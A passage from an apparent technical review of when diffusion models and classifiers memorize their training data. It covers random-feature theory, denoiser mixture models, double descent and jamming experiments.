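After the replacement, the errors still contain products and inverses of large random matrices. A linear pencil is a larger matrix, built from blocks, in which the random matrices appear only to the first power. One block of its inverse is the original complicated expression. For example, with ordinary numbers, the matrix with rows (z, x) and (−x, 1) contains no squares, but the top left entry of its inverse is 1/(z + x²). For Gaussian blocks, the average diagonal entries of the inverse satisfy a few ordinary equations. George and colleagues derive four equations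 in four unknowns and solve them numerically. Bonnaire and colleagues separately derived an equivalent pair of equations with the replica method.

### Splitting the training error

The training error in this model is the denoising loss per coordinate. George and colleagues prove that it has two parts:

training error = floor + σ² × (distance to the empirical score)

The floor is the loss of the empirical score. The distance is the average squared difference, per coordinate, between the network's output and the empirical score on noisy training data. Since the floor does not depend on the network, any change in p that lowers the training error also brings the network closer to the empirical score.

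At high noise, this is weak evidence about copying, because the noisy versions of different examples overlap and the empirical score is close to −y. At low noise, each noisy input is clearly nearest to the example it came from, and the floor is almost zero. In a related model, *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues, 2026) shows that the remaining floor is exponentially small in d.

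At t = 0.01, for example, σ² is about 0.02. A network that has learned the true score exactly has a training error of e^(−2t), or 0.98, while one that has learned the empirical score has a training error near 0. The training error therefore shows which score a network has learned.

The test error is the average squared distance between the network's score and the true score on new data. Its sum over all noise levels bounds how far the generated distribution can be from the true one, so a network with a small test error at every level generates good samples.

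### The crossover at p = n

George and colleagues held the noise at t = 0.01 and varied the number of features, p, for several training set sizes, n. When p was far below n, the training error stayed constant and the test error was small. When p was far above n, the training error was small and the test error was large. The test error rose rapidly around p = n. They found this crossover with ReLU, tanh and sigmoid features.

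Counting conditions explains why the change comes at p = n. Close to a training example x_i, and at low noise, the empirical score is −(y − a·x_i)/σ². To reproduce it around every example, each output coordinate has to satisfy two sets of conditions:

- Its average over the noisy versions of each example must be zero. This gives n conditions.
- Its slope must be −1/σ² in its own direction and zero in the others. This gives d conditions.

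Under Gaussian equivalence, all n + d conditions are linear equations in the p weights of that coordinate. If p is at least n + d, the weights can satisfy all of them. If p is less than n, only all-zero weights satisfy the first set, and they make the slope zero too. No weights can then satisfy every condition, and the ones with the lowest loss give a function close to the true score. At t = 0.01, the true score has a slope of −1, while copying requires a slope of about −50.

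Bonnaire and colleagues ran simulations with d = 100 and p = 6,400, which gives 640,000 trained weights. A training set of 6,400 examples also contains 640,000 numbers, so the threshold is at one trained weight per number in the data. The frozen layer has another 640,000 weights, but they are random and hold no information about the data. Each output coordinate has 6,400 weights, which must satisfy 3,300 conditions with 3,200 examples and 12,900 conditions with 12,800 examples. Between n = 6,300 and n = 6,400, the network can have the slope needed for copying in some directions but not all.

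Cover's linear unit fits up to two random examples per weight because each example constrains only the sign of the output. In this model, each example specifies the output's value and so adds one equation, and p weights can generally satisfy at most p equations.

The network also needs enough features to learn the true score. With fewer than d features, its outputs cannot span all d dimensions, so it cannot return −y for every y. To generalize well, it needs many more than d features but fewer than n. With d = 100 and n = 6,400, a network with 1,000 features would meet both requirements.

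A network with more features than examples does not necessarily copy its training examples. The steep slope requires large weights, so a stronger penalty on large weights limits the slope at low noise. In George and colleagues' calculations, a stronger penalty raised the training error at low noise and lowered the test error.

The result n = p also applies to only one noise level, because George and colleagues use a separate network for each. Bonnaire and colleagues' image generators have 1,000 noise levels, and a separate network of 6,400 features for each would need 640 million trained weights in total. A practical diffusion model uses one set of weights at every level, and the theory does not establish how many examples a shared set could fit. If the threshold were one trained weight per number in the training set, a U-Net (the usual network for image diffusion) with 4 million parameters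 would reach it at about 3,900 photographs of 1,024 pixels. This is a rough guess, because a U-Net also trains all its layers and reuses the same weights across the image.

### One noise draw or many

The loss so far averages over all possible noise, but real training uses a finite number of noise draws. George and colleagues write m for the number of draws per example and solve the model for m = 1 and for infinite m.

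With one draw, each example supplies a single noisy input y and a single target, −ξ/σ. The average target at a given y is the true score, so the task is ordinary regression with noisy labels. The test error shows double descent with a peak at p = n, as in other regression problems with random features.

Past the peak, the network fits every training pair but does not copy the training examples. At low noise, its test error is at least a hundred times smaller than with unlimited draws, and the error keeps falling as p grows. A single draw fixes the output at one point near each example but does not constrain the slope there, so the network does not learn to pull nearby inputs towards the example.

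For values of m in between, George and colleagues ran simulations with d = 100 and p = 2,000. With 200 examples, fewer than the number of features, more draws increased memorization. With 5,000 examples, more draws lowered the test error, because they averaged out the noise in the targets and the network had too few features to fit the empirical score. By m = 100, the results were close to the theory for infinitely many draws.

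Ordinary training draws fresh noise on each pass through the dataset, so m grows with the number of passes. One of Bonnaire and colleagues' runs trained on 1,024 faces for 1.62 million steps, with 512 photographs per step, which comes to about 810,000 draws per photograph. Treating the draws as unlimited is a good approximation for such a run, but a poor one for a model that passes through its data only a few times.

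A longer training run normally means both more noise draws and more steps. To vary the draws alone, George and colleagues trained U-Nets on small images of digits and clothing for 4,000 passes, using a fixed set of m noise vectors. For networks that were large relative to the dataset, the share of copies increased with m. A network can therefore train for a long time without copying much if it is trained with few noise vectors.

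### The spectrum on either side of the threshold

Bonnaire and colleagues follow the same network through training, starting with all trained weights at zero. The speed of learning depends on a p × p matrix whose entries are the products of pairs of features, averaged over the noisy training data. The weights approach their final values exponentially along each eigenvector, at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue. The spectrum, meaning the full set of eigenvalues, therefore determines how quickly the network learns along each eigenvector.

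When n and p are both much larger than d, the eigenvalues form distinct groups. In the table, v² is the variance of the fingerprint, the part of the remainder that all noisy versions of an example share, and b is the variance of the part that changes with the noise. As the noise shrinks towards zero, so does b. The counts are for d = 100 and p = 6,400.

| Eigenvalues | Number at n = 3,200 | Number at n = 12,800 | Effect on learning |
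|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to b | 3,100 | 0 | None |
| From b + v²(1 − √(p/n))² to b + v²(1 + √(p/n))² | 3,200 | 6,300 | The network fits individual examples |
| Large, of order p/d | 100 | 100 | The network learns the true distribution |

The network first learns along the eigenvectors of the d large eigenvalues, and during this stage the training and test losses fall together. Later it learns along the eigenvectors of the middle group, and the training loss continues to fall while the test loss rises.

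The eigenvalues equal to b exist only when p is greater than n + d. Bonnaire and colleagues explain them with the same count as before, in which n + d linear conditions on p numbers leave p − n − d directions free. Weights that start at zero never move in those directions, so the directions affect neither loss.

When n exceeds p, these unused directions are gone, but the middle group remains. Bonnaire and colleagues find that the test loss then stays somewhat above the training loss even after unlimited training, though the gap is much smaller than below the threshold and narrows as n grows. So even in this idealized model, the learned score past n*(p) is only approximately independent of the training set.

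The smallest eigenvalue in the middle group determines how long memorization takes. This time is proportional to n when p is much larger than n, but grows faster closer to the threshold. At very low noise, the formula gives a memorization time about 50 times longer for 3,200 examples than for 400, although the dataset is only eight times larger.

At n = p, the smallest eigenvalue falls to b, and the ratio of memorization time to generalization time grows as 1/t as the noise decreases. Bonnaire and colleagues leave open what this growth means for the learned score, but it implies that networks just below their threshold are especially slow to memorize. An experiment that stops after a finite time could easily place the threshold too low, even in a model where its exact position is known.

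### From fitting the empirical score to generating copies

George and colleagues define memorization as learning a score close to the empirical one. To check whether this leads to copies, they ran the generation process 5,000 times, starting each run at t = 0.1 from a noisy version of a random training example, not from pure noise. They counted copies by the usual one-third rule. With 50 noise draws, the share of copies was high when n was smaller than p and zero when n was larger.

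Starting from a noisy example makes this a weaker test than generating from pure noise. In high dimensions, a noisy example at t = 0.1 is only about 0.31 times as far from its original as from any other example, so it would count as a copy before the run began. The test still distinguishes the two scores, because with the true score the run would end at a new point, for which the ratio is about 0.43. The test shows that a network with p greater than n keeps a sample near an example once it is there.

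Whether a run from pure noise would ever get near an example is a separate question, and Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues give reason for doubt. They study extremely wide networks whose weights barely move during training (known as lazy training), with n proportional to d. Such a network behaves like a model with unlimited fixed features, so it is always on the memorizing side of n = p. Its training has three phases:

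1. The network learns a linear score that generalizes.
2. The training error vanishes. Around each example the learned score has a narrow peak that fits the data, but everywhere else it turns into the score of pure noise, −y/σ².
3. The network reaches the empirical score, which copies.

The score −y/σ² would be correct if every training example were a list of zeros. With this score, Tweedie's formula gives (y − y)/a = 0 as the best guess of the clean example, whatever the input. A sample that never enters one of the narrow peaks is therefore neither a copy nor a good sample. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues prove that the generated samples follow a Gaussian distribution in the high-dimensional limit, and that a training error of zero does not imply copying.

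The conditions for fitting the empirical score suggest that the random-feature network behaves similarly. The linear part of its features responds the same way to all inputs, so a network with a slope of −1/σ² around the training examples tends to have that slope elsewhere too. When n is greater than p, the network cannot fit the empirical score, so it cannot copy training examples by doing so. When n is less than p, it can fit the empirical score on noisy training data, but the calculation does not show that it would generate copies from pure noise.

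### Structured data and prompts

Standard Gaussian data have no structure beyond their mean and variance, and their score is a linear function. Real images are harder to learn and lie close to a set of much lower dimension. George and colleagues also solve the model for Gaussian data that fill only D of the d dimensions. When D is one fifth of d, the change from generalization to memorization occurs only in the part of the score within those D dimensions.

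Several papers from 2026 extend the calculation. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Memorization and Malign Generalization in Conditional Diffusion Models with Random Features*, mention one by George and Macris on data on a manifold (a smooth, possibly curved surface) and one by Urfin and colleagues that covers any finite number of noise draws. *Denoising Score Matching in Diffusion Models* (2026) limits the rank of the network's output (the number of independent directions it can take). It also describes how Urfin and colleagues tried to reduce memorization by discarding part of the spectrum.

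Kim and Lee add a condition to each example, such as a caption or a low-resolution version of the image. Each condition belongs to only one training example, so the empirical score given that condition points to that image. The lowest possible training error is therefore exactly zero at every noise level.

In Kim and Lee's model, more informative conditions lower the training loss, and memorization begins at smaller widths. A network of a given size can therefore copy from a larger training set when the prompts are detailed. Kim and Lee count reproducing an image from its own training condition as memorization, even if few other images fit that condition. With a very informative condition, a model that had learned the true distribution would also come close to the training image.

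For new conditions, a very wide network's best guess moves closer to the correct average image for the condition as the width grows, but the variation around that average disappears. Kim and Lee call this malign generalization. It resembles the second phase in Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues' theory, where the best guess is zero, the average of the data, whatever the noisy input.

Kim and Lee observed both effects in U-Nets that enlarge photographs of faces to 32 by 32 pixels. The network copied a training photograph when conditioned on an 8-by-8 version of it, and produced new faces that were nearly identical to one another when conditioned on an 8-by-8 version of a new photograph. With 2-by-2 conditions and otherwise identical training, the samples varied for both training and new photographs.

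## Models that compare copying with learning the distribution

In the random-feature model, copying ends at n = p because no setting of the weights can reproduce the empirical score beyond that point. A network might also stop copying while it still has the capacity to memorize many examples, because learning the true distribution gives a lower training loss. In *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2025) work out when this should happen for a denoiser simple enough that there are formulas for the training loss from copying and from learning the distribution.

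### A denoiser made of components

The data come from K well-separated clusters in d dimensions. In the experiments, each cluster is a Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction around its center. The denoiser has M components, each a point μ_i with d trained coordinates, and one trained variance s² that all the components share. It returns the best guess of the clean example for data from M equally likely Gaussian clusters with these centers and this variance:

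D(y) = [a·s²·y + σ²·(w_1·μ_1 + … + w_M·μ_M)] / (a²·s² + σ²)

The weights w_i add up to one and favor the components closest to the noisy input.

With K components at the true cluster centers and s² = 1, this denoiser is ideal for the true distribution. With n components at the training examples and s² = 0, it is ideal for the training set and only copies those examples. A denoiser with more than K components can still match the true one, because the extra components get no weight if they are far enough away. Generalizing therefore requires only K components, while memorizing the whole training set requires n.

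For sizes in between, Buchanan and colleagues define a partially memorizing denoiser. It stores M of the training examples as its components, leaves out the other n − M, and sets s² to zero. Every sample it generates is a copy of a stored example. When M is small, its loss is high on both training data and new data, so a small gap between training loss and test loss does not rule out copying.

The paper's hypothesis is that training yields whichever of the two behaviors has the lower training loss. More exactly, for some weighting of the noise levels, a trained denoiser with M components copies if and only if the partially memorizing denoiser's training loss is no higher than the true denoiser's.

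### The crossover between the two losses

The loss in this model is the average squared distance between D(y) and the clean example. A denoiser's excess loss is its loss minus that of the ideal denoiser for the training set, which recovers the clean example almost exactly except at very high noise.

The true denoiser recognizes the right cluster, but within the cluster it can only estimate the original point by combining the noisy input with the center. The remaining variance in each coordinate is 1/(1 + a²/σ²), which equals σ² because a² + σ² = 1. The denoiser's excess loss is therefore about d·σ².

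The partially memorizing denoiser has almost no excess loss on the M examples it stores. For any other example, it returns a stored example from the same cluster or an average of several. The squared distance between two random points in a cluster is about 2d, and the squared distance from a random point to the center is about d. The excess loss is therefore about C·(1 − M/n)·d, where C is between 1 and 2. At low noise, the denoiser returns a single stored example, so C is close to 2.

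Buchanan and colleagues prove both estimates for large d, when n grows no faster than a power of d. The two losses are equal at

M* = n × (1 − (average of σ²)/C)

The average is over the noise levels, weighted as in the loss. If σ is uniform between 0 and 1, the average of σ² is one third, and with C = 2 the crossover is at 0.83n. Neither d nor K appears in the formula, so for a given weighting and C the crossover is a fixed fraction of n.

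### Where trained denoisers begin to copy

To test this, Buchanan and colleagues trained 20 denoisers of different sizes in each of 64 settings, with n from 50 to 200, d from 30 to 60 and K from 3 to 12. They counted copies by the usual one-third rule and defined the switch as the smallest M at which at least half of the generated samples were copies. The switch came at M ≈ 0.8n throughout, and the fitted formula predicted it to within one or two components on average. They found a similar switch with a second kind of data, small pictures of clothing in random colors.

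Every denoiser started out nearly copying training examples, with its components placed at random examples and a variance of one millionth. During training, the smaller denoisers moved away from those examples and ended up close to the true denoiser. Because they started out nearly copying, difficulty finding copies does not explain why they stopped.

Buchanan and colleagues fitted the value 0.8 by choosing the weighting of noise levels that made the crossover match the experiments. Their theory predicted only that the crossover would be proportional to n and independent of d and K. In training they used a different weighting, a²/σ², which makes the lowest noise levels dominate. With that weighting the formula puts M* at practically n, because at low noise each example that isn't stored adds a lot to the loss.

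The trained denoisers thus began to copy at smaller sizes than would be expected from their training loss if the two idealized denoisers were the only possible solutions. Intermediate solutions were also possible. As M grew, the learned variance fell steadily and the components moved closer to training examples, even among denoisers that still generalized. The variance stayed above zero at every size before the end of the transition. Comparing the two idealized denoisers locates the switch to copying well once the weighting has been fitted, but it does not describe what the trained denoisers learn as M approaches that point.

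### Room to copy without copying

Consider a denoiser with 160 components. If C = 2, a switch at 0.8n corresponds to an average σ² of 0.4, so the true denoiser has an excess loss of 0.4 per coordinate whatever the size of the training set. The cost of copying rises with n:

| Training examples | Excess loss per coordinate when storing 160 of them | Expected behavior |
|---|---|---|
| 160 | 0 | Copies, and can store the whole set |
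| 180 | 0.22 | Copies, but cannot store the whole set |
| 200 | 0.40 | Switches |
| 250 | 0.72 | Generalizes |
| 1,000 | 1.68 | Generalizes |

The last two rows extend the proportional rule beyond the training sets in the experiments. At n = 1,000, the denoiser could still store 160 examples exactly as it did at n = 160, however much data was added. It stops copying because ignoring the other 840 examples gives a higher loss than learning the clusters.

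The threshold n*(p), as defined by the empirical score, is 160 examples for this denoiser, but an experimenter who counts copies would place it at 200. Between 160 and 200 examples, the denoiser uses its limited capacity to store some of the examples, as the staircase network in the first section could also do. Above 200, it could still store some of them but no longer does. Where a network switches from copying to generalizing can therefore reflect a preference in training rather than a limit on what the network can represent.

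The switch comes at about 0.8 trained weights per number in the training set, close to the random-feature model's one per number. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because a component is a list of d numbers, like a training example, and so can hold exactly one example. Deep networks have no such slots and can reuse the same weights for parts of many images. The nearest counterpart in a neural network is the two-layer ReLU model in *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2026), where copying corresponds to weights that store raw training samples.

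Real data also differ from equal, round clusters, in which every example is equally worth storing. *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) tests a theory in which copying disappears first where examples are dense and last where they are sparse. If the theory is right, a single U-Net should produce both copies and new images, and copying should fade gradually as the training set grows. Training time is another complication. Bonnaire and colleagues found that memorization time grows in proportion to n, so training may end before an image generator reaches the solution with the lowest loss.

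### How large a network each score needs

In the mixture model, each stored example takes one component. In *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models*, the ReLU network that approximates the empirical score likewise has a size roughly proportional to n. The network that approximates the true score has about ε^(−d/2β) parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors, where ε is the permitted error and β is the smoothness of the data density, roughly the number of derivatives it has.

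This form is compact because its size does not grow with n, but that size can still be enormous. For photographs with d = 1,024, a density with β = 2 and an error of 0.1, it is 10^256. To bring it below 32,768, the size of Bonnaire and colleagues' largest training set, β would have to be at least 113. The comparison favors the true score only when the density is extremely smooth, the dimension is low or the training set is extremely large. Real images may be easier because they lie close to a set of much lower dimension, but the theorem does not use that structure.

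The paper's results bound different quantities in different directions:

| Quantity | Kind of bound |
|---|---|
| Difference in training loss between the true and empirical scores | Lower, of order d/σ² at low noise for well-separated clusters |
| Steepest slope of the empirical score | Lower and upper, both growing as 1/σ⁴ at low noise |
| Network size for the empirical score | Upper, about n |
| Network size for the true score | Upper, about ε^(−d/2β) |

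Proving that small networks cannot copy the training set would require a lower bound on the number of parameters needed to copy it. The lower bound on the slope does not provide this, because a steep slope requires large weights but not necessarily many of them. Some deep networks also fit n labels with about √n parameters, which is another reason not to assume that copying requires n parameters.

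When parameters have fixed precision, the counting argument for labels also applies here and gives a lower bound that grows with n, because different training sets have different empirical scores. The argument does not cover approximate copies of ordinary photographs.

### Width, weight decay and pruning

Ye and colleagues also trained networks on data from eight Gaussian clusters. With 10,000 examples, wider networks fitted the true distribution better, and strong weight decay (a penalty on large weights) hurt performance. With 3,200 examples, wide networks and networks with light weight decay copied heavily and generalized poorly, but a moderate width or a suitable penalty prevented this. The best width thus depends on the size of the training set, as a capacity threshold would imply.

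The result for weight decay suggests that something other than the number of parameters matters, since the penalty leaves that number unchanged. As in the random-feature model, weight decay limits how steep the learned score can be.

In another experiment, a network with 12 million parameters copied less as the dimension of the data rose. This is consistent with a limit on capacity, because each higher-dimensional example contains more numbers to store. However, fewer accidental near-matches also occur under the one-third rule in higher dimensions, so part of the decline may come from how copying was measured.

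In the paper's pruning experiment, Ye and colleagues started with a diffusion transformer of 72 attention heads, trained for 100,000 steps on 5,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10. They removed some of the heads and trained the rest for another 5,000 steps. Their method scores each head by how strongly the loss responds to it, giving more weight to low noise levels, and removes the heads with the lowest scores. For comparison, they removed heads at random. In the table, FID measures how far the generated images are, as a group, from real ones, so lower is better.

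| Heads removed | Share of copies | FID |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | 15.5 |
| 20%, lowest scores | 68.6% | 15.1 |
| 20%, at random | 66.9% | 17.1 |
| 40%, lowest scores | 58.6% | 16.5 |
| 40%, at random | 55.7% | 20.2 |

Removing attention heads at random reduced copying slightly more than the method's careful selection did, but it clearly lowered image quality. Even with 40% of the heads removed, more than half of the images were copies. Attention heads hold about a third of the weights in a standard transformer layer, so removing 40% of them took away less than a seventh of the network's weights.

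The drop in copying after pruning is consistent with a limit on capacity, but the experiment can't show that reduced capacity caused it. Removing heads also disrupts what the network has already stored, and 5,000 steps of further training may be too few to store it again. Training the pruned networks for another 100,000 steps would show whether the copies return.

### Networks of equal size with different wiring

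In a fully connected layer, every unit receives every input. Convolutional networks are sparsely connected, so each unit receives only a few inputs, such as a small patch of an image. *What Architectural Inductive Bias Makes Diffusion Models Succeed?*, a 2026 ICML paper, proves that sparse connectivity makes memorization strictly harder than full connectivity does, and controlled denoising experiments support the result. The proof concerns which solutions gradient descent favors, so it does not show that sparsely connected networks cannot represent copies of the training data.

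Liang, Singh and colleagues (2026) develop a closely related theory for two-layer ReLU networks that predict a number, in *Does Sparse Connectivity Improve Generalization?* The theory starts from a limit on how sharply curved the loss can be where training settles. Along a direction with curvature c, a gradient descent step of size η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηc. If c is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last. With η = 0.1, training can settle only where the curvature is at most 20.

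A unit that is active on many training inputs adds a lot to the curvature, so its weights have to stay small, while a unit that is active on only one input adds little and can have weights large enough to fit that input individually. In high dimensions, if the inputs lie on a sphere, a hyperplane can separate any one of them from the rest, so a fully connected network can give each input its own unit. Small patches are harder to separate because many images contain similar ones.

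Liang and colleagues illustrate this with three numbers, z1, z2 and z3, whose squares add up to 1. The network's nine inputs are z1, 0, 0, z2, 0, 0, z3, 0, 0. If each unit receives three neighboring inputs, patches such as (z1, 0, 0) all lie on one line, and a cut can isolate only the values at the ends. If each unit receives every third input, one of the patches is (z1, z2, z3). These patches lie on a sphere, where a cut can isolate any of them. The two networks can have the same number of parameters and the same training data, yet the second can fit individual examples far more easily.

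For data spread evenly over a sphere, Liang and colleagues prove that the gap between training error and test error shrinks roughly as n^(−1/6) when the patches are small, so halving the gap takes about 64 times as many examples. The bound holds for networks of any width, so it does not come from a shortage of parameters and contains no threshold n*(p). The protection against memorization does depend on the data. They also prove that a sparsely connected network can fit some datasets perfectly at a stable solution, because a cut can isolate individual patches. They found that patches of natural photographs from CIFAR-10 are hard to isolate this way.

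The theory covers plain gradient descent on two-layer networks, and Liang and colleagues leave deep networks to future work. Image generators are deep and usually train with other optimizers, so the exact limit of 2/η does not apply to them.

A network's connections can also limit what it can represent. If each output pixel depends only on a small patch of the noisy image, and several training images contain similar patches, the network cannot identify which image the patch came from, even with more parameters. Marion and Wu cite Kamb and Ganguli's proposal that this locality, together with the reuse of weights across the image, determines a model's ability to generate new images.

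Trained image generators seem to work locally. In *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization*, Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and colleagues (2025) compared pre-trained models with the ideal denoisers for their training sets and found a local bias across a variety of architectures. This bias may come from the data, since *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* shows that the best linear denoiser, which has no convolutional structure, has similar locality. According to a survey, *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026), the most accurate analytical model of trained networks so far uses locality derived from the data.

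How a large network is connected still affects how well it generalizes. *On Inductive Biases That Enable Generalization in Diffusion Transformers* reports that restricting a diffusion transformer's attention windows improved its generalization, and that the result depended on the window size and on which layers were restricted. The restriction limits which parts of the image a position can draw on without changing the number of parameters.

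## Trained classifiers and the double descent peak

The first tests of how much trained networks can memorize used classifiers, several years before the work on diffusion models. Memorization is easy to measure in a classifier because the experimenter only has to check whether the network gives each training image its assigned label.

### Random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues randomly labeled the 50,000 training photographs of the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset and trained standard image classifiers on them. The networks had 1.2 to 1.7 million parameters, or 24 to 35 per photograph. All of them fitted more than 99% of the random labels, and several fitted every one, but on new photographs they did no better than guessing. Training used the same settings as with the true labels and took only a small constant factor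 longer. The networks could also fit images made of random pixels.

The training set was far smaller than the largest one that networks of this size can memorize. The same paper contains the construction with 2n + d parameters described earlier, which needs 102,352 parameters for 50,000 photographs of 2,352 numbers each. The networks in the experiment had 12 to 17 times as many. The experiment also showed that ordinary training finds a memorizing solution when networks have this many parameters.

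Zhang and colleagues also gave random labels to the 1.28 million photographs of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The network learned 95.2% of the labels. The researchers had not adjusted the training settings for random labels and thought that doing so might bring the figure to 100%. Weight decay lowered the figure to 87.8%, and it kept one of the smaller networks from fitting random labels on CIFAR-10 at all. A network can therefore fail to fit random labels because of how it is trained, even if it has the capacity to fit them.

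When trained on true labels without regularization, one of the networks that had fitted all the random labels also fitted its whole training set, and it classified 86% of new photographs correctly. A lack of capacity therefore cannot explain why it generalized. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that if these networks could in effect compute only simple functions, their training error on random labels would have been high.

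The argument does not apply to generators, because they have much more to store per example. The 50,000 random labels come to about 166,000 bits, while the raw pixels of the photographs come to 1.2 billion bits.

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) studied the order in which networks learn. They trained a network from 100 different starting points, each time for a single pass through the data. With real data, the 100 networks tended to get the same images right, which suggests that they first learned patterns shared by many images. When the inputs were noise, all the examples were about equally hard.

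Arpit and colleagues also reported that larger datasets take more passes to fit, and that the increase is much steeper for noise than for real data. They concluded that with enough examples "the representational capacity is simply insufficient, and memorization is not feasible". Bonnaire and colleagues named this idea the architectural regularization threshold eight years later. However, Arpit and colleagues measured the rise in training time, not the threshold itself.

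Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, found that a wide convolutional network needs fewer passes to memorize random labels when the dataset is larger. Their fitted curve gives almost 60 passes to reach 95% accuracy on 3,125 photographs, but only about 36 on 50,000. Each pass through the larger set takes 16 times as many training steps, so the total number of steps rises about tenfold.

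The width at which networks could fit the whole training set within 100 passes grew roughly as n^0.4 for random labels. The number of parameters grows roughly as the square of the width, so it grew as about n^0.8, slightly more slowly than the training set. For random pixels, the number of parameters grew faster, between n^1.0 and n^1.4 by the same conversion.

Data augmentation, which trains a network on altered versions of each image such as random crops and mirror images, can push a classifier past its capacity without any new photographs. In *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization*, Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues (2022) found that networks trained on random labels with augmentation still learn useful features and memorize only in their last layers. They argue that the altered copies make the sample too large for the network to memorize in a harmful way.

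### Why the error peaks

Double descent has a simple explanation in least squares, the standard method for fitting a weighted sum to data. Suppose each example has p features, all independent standard Gaussian numbers, and its label is a weighted sum of the features plus noise. Least squares chooses the weights with the smallest squared error on n examples. If p is larger than n, many sets of weights fit exactly, and the usual choice is the set whose squared weights have the smallest sum. Gradient descent reaches this solution if it starts with all weights at zero.

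With one example and one feature, the fitted weight must account for all the noise in the label, so its error is the noise divided by the feature. If the feature is 0.01, the error is 100 times the noise. With one example and 200 features, the smallest change that fits the noise is spread over all 200 weights. Its squared size is the squared noise divided by the sum of the squared features, or about 1/200 of the squared noise. The network fits the noisy label exactly in both cases, but this badly distorts its predictions for new examples only in the first case.

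In general, let k be the smaller of n and p, and K the larger. The noise in the training labels adds an error on new examples equal to the noise variance times the average sum of k diagonal entries in the inverse of a random k × k matrix. For Gaussian features, each entry averages 1/(K − k − 1). The noise variance is therefore multiplied by

p/(n − p − 1) if p is less than n − 1

n/(p − n − 1) if p is greater than n + 1

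With 100 examples, this gives:

| Number of features, p | Multiple of the noise variance |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 98 | 98 |
| 110 | 11.1 |
| 200 | 1.01 |

For p = 99, 100 or 101, the average is infinite. Near the threshold, some combination of the features usually varies very little across the training set, so fitting the noise along that combination takes large weights. New examples vary by a normal amount along it, and the large weights turn that variation into very large prediction errors.

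A second source of error appears past the threshold. The examples determine only n of the p directions in which the weights can vary, so on average the solution misses a fraction 1 − n/p of the signal, or half at p = 200. The second descent therefore ends lower than the first only if the added features help enough to predict the label.

Swapping n and p leaves the multiple unchanged, so adding data can also cause the peak. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) describes this effect. With 100 features, going from 50 examples to 90 raises the multiple from 1.02 to 10. The extra examples also cut the missing share of the signal from a half to a tenth, but this gain outweighs the added noise only if the signal's variance is more than about 22 times the noise variance.

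### Effective model complexity

Physicists had observed such peaks in particular models decades earlier. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues named the pattern double descent in a 2019 paper and proposed that it was general. They demonstrated it in random-feature models, two-layer networks and ensembles of decision trees. Until then, textbooks had taught that test error follows a single U-shaped curve as a model becomes more complex.

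Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, extended the result to deep networks. To say where the peak should be, they defined the effective model complexity (EMC) of a training procedure:

EMC = the largest n for which the average training error is at most ε

The average is over training sets of n examples drawn from a given distribution, and ε is a small tolerance, which they set to 0.1. A training procedure includes the architecture, the optimizer and the length of training. They conjectured that test error peaks where the EMC is close to n, and that any change that raises the EMC lowers test error when the EMC is well below or well above n.

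"Deep Double Descent" (Nakkiran et al., 2019) defines a training procedure's effective model complexity (EMC) as the largest number of examples it can fit with near-zero training error, and predicts that test error peaks when the EMC is close to the size of the training set. Experiments with convolutional networks and transformers support this. Wrong labels, data augmentation and additional examples make a training set harder to fit, and each moved the peak towards larger networks. Longer training raises the EMC, so a large network can pass through the peak during a single run, with test error that falls, rises and falls again. In random-feature models, the EMC equals the number of features, p, and the peak occurs where p equals the number of training examples, n.

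Transformers of certain sizes that translated German into English had a higher test loss when trained on 18,000 examples than when trained on 4,000. Fitting the larger set takes a larger model, so its test loss peaked at model sizes that were already past the peak for the smaller set. Some convolutional networks did not improve when trained on four times as many photographs.

The peak is most pronounced when some labels are wrong. On CIFAR-10 with correct labels, the test error of one family of networks levelled off near the threshold rather than peaking, but on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it peaked even without added label errors. Stopping training early usually removes the peak, because the network then never fits its training set. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) suggests that this may be why studies of how language models improve with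 size generally do not show double descent.

Nakkiran and colleagues give the same intuition for deep networks as for least squares. At the threshold, effectively only one solution fits the data, and the noise distorts it badly. A larger network has many such solutions, and training tends to find one that absorbs the noise and still does well on new data. Windows on Theory's *Deep Double Descent* (2019), a blog post about this work, gives the example of a degree-1,000 polynomial fitted by gradient descent, which passes through every training point and still follows the true function closely.

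### Jamming experiments

Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2018), in *The jamming transition as a paradigm to understand the loss landscape*, used only the training loss to locate the threshold of deep networks. The term "jamming" comes from the physics of grains in a box, which can all avoid touching at low density but jam above a critical density. In the analogy, each training example is a constraint, and the parameters provide the freedom to satisfy it.

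The training data were random points on a sphere, each randomly labeled +1 or −1, and the networks were fully connected with ReLU activations. The loss counts an example only if the network's output falls short of a fixed margin on the correct side, so it is exactly zero once every example meets the margin. The threshold was found by starting with a network wide enough to fit the data and making it narrower until training failed.

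In networks with about 8,000 parameters, the threshold was between 2.8 and 2.9 examples per parameter, or about 23,000 examples. Training reached zero loss below this range and got stuck above it. Within the range, the networks were still changing after 10 million steps. Just past the threshold, the number of examples that missed the margin jumped from zero to about 0.75 per parameter, or about 6,000. The networks misclassified few of these at first, so the threshold for classifying every example correctly is slightly higher.

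This is more than the two random examples per weight that a linear unit can fit, but of the same order of magnitude. Networks of different depths had nearly the same threshold for a given number of parameters, so gradient descent does not seem to find the bit-extraction solutions, which depend on depth.

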